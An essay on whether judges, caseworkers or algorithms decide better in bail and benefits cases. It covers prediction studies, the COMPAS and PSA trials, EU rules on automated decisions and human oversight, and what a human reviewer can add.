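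The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan write that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently. Psychologists call this unwanted variation "noise" and distinguish it from bias, which pushes decisions in one direction. If half the caseworkers would stop the claimant's payments and half would continue them, the office's decisions are noisy even if nobody there is biased against her.

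Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report extreme differences between judges in asylum cases, even where courts assign cases at random. They also cite evidence of bias against people from other groups. Judges also seem to consider fewer factors than they claim. In one bail experiment, a simple rule using only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants.

Tiredness and hunger may also affect decisions. In 2011 Shai Danziger and his colleagues reported that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last, so the study is only weak evidence that hunger makes judges harsher.

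Some differences between judges reflect their values. A strict judge knowingly detains more people who would have behaved well in order to release fewer who would have behaved badly. That is not irrational, but a defendant may go to jail because his case came before her instead of another judge.

### Judges and predictions

A judge at a bail hearing has to predict what a defendant will do if released. Researchers can check her prediction only for the people she releases. If she jails a man because she expects him to flee, nobody finds out whether he would have. Researchers can't safely assume that he would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and record, because she may have noticed something that the data leave out, such as a gang tattoo. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

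In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues published a partial solution based on bail cases from New York City. They trained a program to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know how all 90 behaved. They can have the program choose the 10 it rates riskiest to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the program's 80 missed court, the program chose better at the same release rate. Researchers still have to make assumptions about how the defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have behaved, and test how much the results depend on those assumptions.

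In the simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the program could cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that judges erred most with high-risk defendants, whom they tended to release if the current charge was minor. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest.

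Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict what the judges would decide. The program's decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own, presumably because it had learned their general policy without their lapses. An office could therefore use its caseworkers as the standard for a machine and get one that decides better than they do.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, obtained a result less favourable to software. They studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants that did not mention race. Participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Dressel and Farid compared predictors by how often they were right.

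*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that the participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?* notes that the claim that lay people match COMPAS is about these pooled answers. A judge at a bail hearing, however, usually decides alone. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that a defendant's age and number of prior convictions were enough to match COMPAS. The participants also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones, even though they did not know anyone's race.

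Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether they were right, which judges seldom find out. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and gave this feedback to only some of them. On the original cases, people again did about as well as COMPAS. But when the task was to predict arrests for violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time and people without feedback only 60%. Only 11% of these defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so a prediction that none of them would be arrested for one would also have been right 89% of the time.

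Ranking people by risk is a better test. In one set of cases, Lin and colleagues added ten facts about each person, including work and drinking. The half whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The half that a standard checklist ranked riskiest included 74%. The extra detail hardly helped the participants, which counts against the view that people decide better because they see the whole person. However, the participants were lay people reading short descriptions, not judges questioning someone in court.

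### A trial with a real judge

Kosuke Imai and his colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score based on age and criminal history, in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each hearing, a judge decided whether to release a defendant on a signature or require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw the score and a recommendation.

Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. They counted a decision as a mistake if the judge required cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone on a signature who then missed court or committed a crime. The judge agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, but seeing it did not significantly change the rate of mistakes.

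The researchers could estimate this difference even though they did not know how the people who had to pay would have behaved if released on a signature. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases. Because the cases were split at random, about the same number of people in each half, B, would have behaved well if released on a signature.

| | Released and behaved well | Released and misbehaved | Needlessly required to pay | Total mistakes |
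|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 590 | 150 | B − 590 | B − 440 |
| Judge with score | 598 | 152 | B − 598 | B − 446 |

Nobody knows B, but it cancels out when we subtract one total from the other. In this invented example, using the score prevents six mistakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial had no cases in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how it would have performed. Even so, the score would have required cash bail from more people for whom it was unnecessary than the judge did. Llama 3, an older LLM, was also harsher than the judge when it had the same facts about each defendant.

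These results do not contradict those of Kleinberg and colleagues, who used a more complex program and compared it with judges at the same release rate. In the half of the trial where the judge did not see the PSA's recommendations, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge required it in 25%. Some of the PSA's extra mistakes may therefore come from where officials set its cut-off. The trial also covered only one county, and the researchers describe their analysis of the interim data as an illustration of their method. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial of the PSA in Utah, in which the researchers had all the information available to the judges.

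### Why accurate prediction is not enough

In these studies, a better decision-maker is one who guesses right more often, or whose decisions lead to fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail. None of these is the same as deciding well morally. Counting mistakes, for example, treats a needless demand for cash and the release of someone who misses court as equally bad. Data cannot settle how bad each mistake is, but the comparison between the judge and the PSA depends on it. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable if a needless demand for cash was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who misses court. For violent crime, 0.35 times was enough.

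The outcomes are also imperfect measures. Arrest records miss crimes that nobody reports, and they depend partly on where the police patrol. Even if the judge could predict with certainty that a mother would miss her hearing, she would still have to decide whether that justified separating the mother from her children, or whether a text reminder the day before would be enough.

At sentencing, judges also consider what an offender deserves. A judge could be worse than a program at prediction and better at everything else, but nobody has shown that judges who predict badly make up for it in this way.

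### Whether machines should explain more than people do

It is not always easy to see how officials reach their decisions, a problem people often raise about algorithms. American federal courts say they weigh up to thirteen factors when deciding whether shoppers would confuse two trademarks, but only two seem to affect the outcome, according to a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

In 2019 John Zerilli and his co-authors argued that people hold machines to a standard of transparency that humans do not meet. If a caseworker stops the claimant's payments, we expect him to give a reason, such as that she could have telephoned, but we don't expect him to explain how his brain reached the decision. Zerilli and his co-authors think that software should give the same kind of explanation, and that it is usually unreasonable to demand an account of its inner workings.

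Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations, such as automated transport, do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. If a driver says she didn't see a cyclist, other people know roughly what went wrong. If a car's software fails to detect a cyclist, engineers need to know how its design caused the failure, because thousands of other cars may be running the same software.

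The benefits office needs both kinds of explanation. The claimant needs a reason she can dispute, and a list of weights would not help her. But somebody at the office needs to know that the score adds 0.6 for every change of address, because this affects everyone who moves to nurse a relative. A caseworker who held changes of address against people would affect only the claimants he dealt with.

In a February 2025 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. It also held that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

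### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as stopping a benefit does. But an organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation allows it and includes suitable safeguards. In the first two situations, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A benefits office would probably rely on legislation, so the claimant's rights would depend on its terms.

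Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might seem able to avoid it by having a clerk approve whatever the software proposes. In December 2023 the Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A person who had been refused a loan wanted information about their credit score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the benefits office bought its risk score from a company and nearly always followed it, producing the score might likewise count as the decision, even if an official signed the letter.

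Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits.

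These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The claimant therefore cannot rely on Article 14 until December 2027.

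### Whether people correct the machine

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that the policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people mostly can't. People follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, and explanations do not reliably help them tell which are which. Green also worries that requiring oversight makes faulty software seem acceptable. He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use the software.

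Part of the problem is time. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges' decisions to overrule a bail algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

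The remaining judges did better than the algorithm. They seem to have paid attention to useful details, such as aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. Only 62 judges took part, so the evidence for these differences is tentative. Still, it suggests that discretion can improve decisions, though perhaps not those of most people who have it.

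Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges simply follow an algorithm's scores, which is a common worry among critics of human oversight. Judges override the scores often, and in Virginia they came to follow them less over time. But judges are used to making up their own minds, and a junior official with many files and little time may defer more.

### Huq's case against a general right

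Huq considers four reasons for a right to a human decision and concludes that none justifies a general right. Such a right might make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, ensure reasoned decisions about individuals, or prevent wider harm to society. The first reason, accuracy, is the easiest to doubt. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a program that located defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes.

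Huq also points out that people are involved in every machine decision, if only in designing the system. He thinks the dispute is about when they should be involved. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. A score is well calibrated, in the usual sense, if about 67% of the people with a score of 0.67 go on to do what it predicts.

Calibration alone would not help the claimant, because a well-calibrated score could still count her move to her father's flat against her. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads Huq as supporting a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Such a right is closer to what she needs, but somebody still has to decide what makes one decision better than another.

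In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the purposes of Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to support people's agency in other ways besides putting a human in the loop.

### What a reviewer could do for the claimant

Nevada planned to have software draft rulings on unemployment benefits for a human referee to review and sign. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed with a draft would revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. In five minutes, a referee could read the claimant's letter but probably couldn't telephone her. Signing the draft would also be less trouble than setting off an investigation.

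A reviewer who read the letter could consider her father's illness, which cannot affect the fourteen-day rule or the risk score. He could also notice if the LLM had written a kind paragraph about her father and then suspended her payments. If he had the authority to change the decision, she would have someone to argue with, and a responsibility gap would be less likely.

Other defects are harder to see one file at a time. A reviewer sees only one run of the LLM, so he would not know that it might have decided differently on the next. The office could discover this more easily by running each case several times. The reviewer might also restore this claimant's payments without realising that the score penalises everybody who moves to nurse a relative, because somebody would have to examine thousands of decisions together to find that out. If he disliked the claimant's accent, his bias would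 be a further defect, which the software might not have had.

Suppose the LLM stops 200 claimants' payments, 50 of them wrongly. The reviewer restores payments to 60 people, only 30 of whom had lost them wrongly. There are still 50 mistakes, because 20 people have wrongly lost their money and 30 are wrongly keeping it. A study that only counted mistakes would find no improvement. Yet most people would think it worse to leave a carer without rent money than to pay somebody for a month too long, so the reviewer has probably done some good. This is a reason to let reviewers restore payments but not stop them, although a prejudiced reviewer could still restore payments only to people he liked.

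It also matters when he reviews the decision. If he reviews it before it takes effect, the claimant may never know that the LLM got it wrong. If he reviews it only on appeal, she has to find and fill in the form while her father is dying, with no money coming in.
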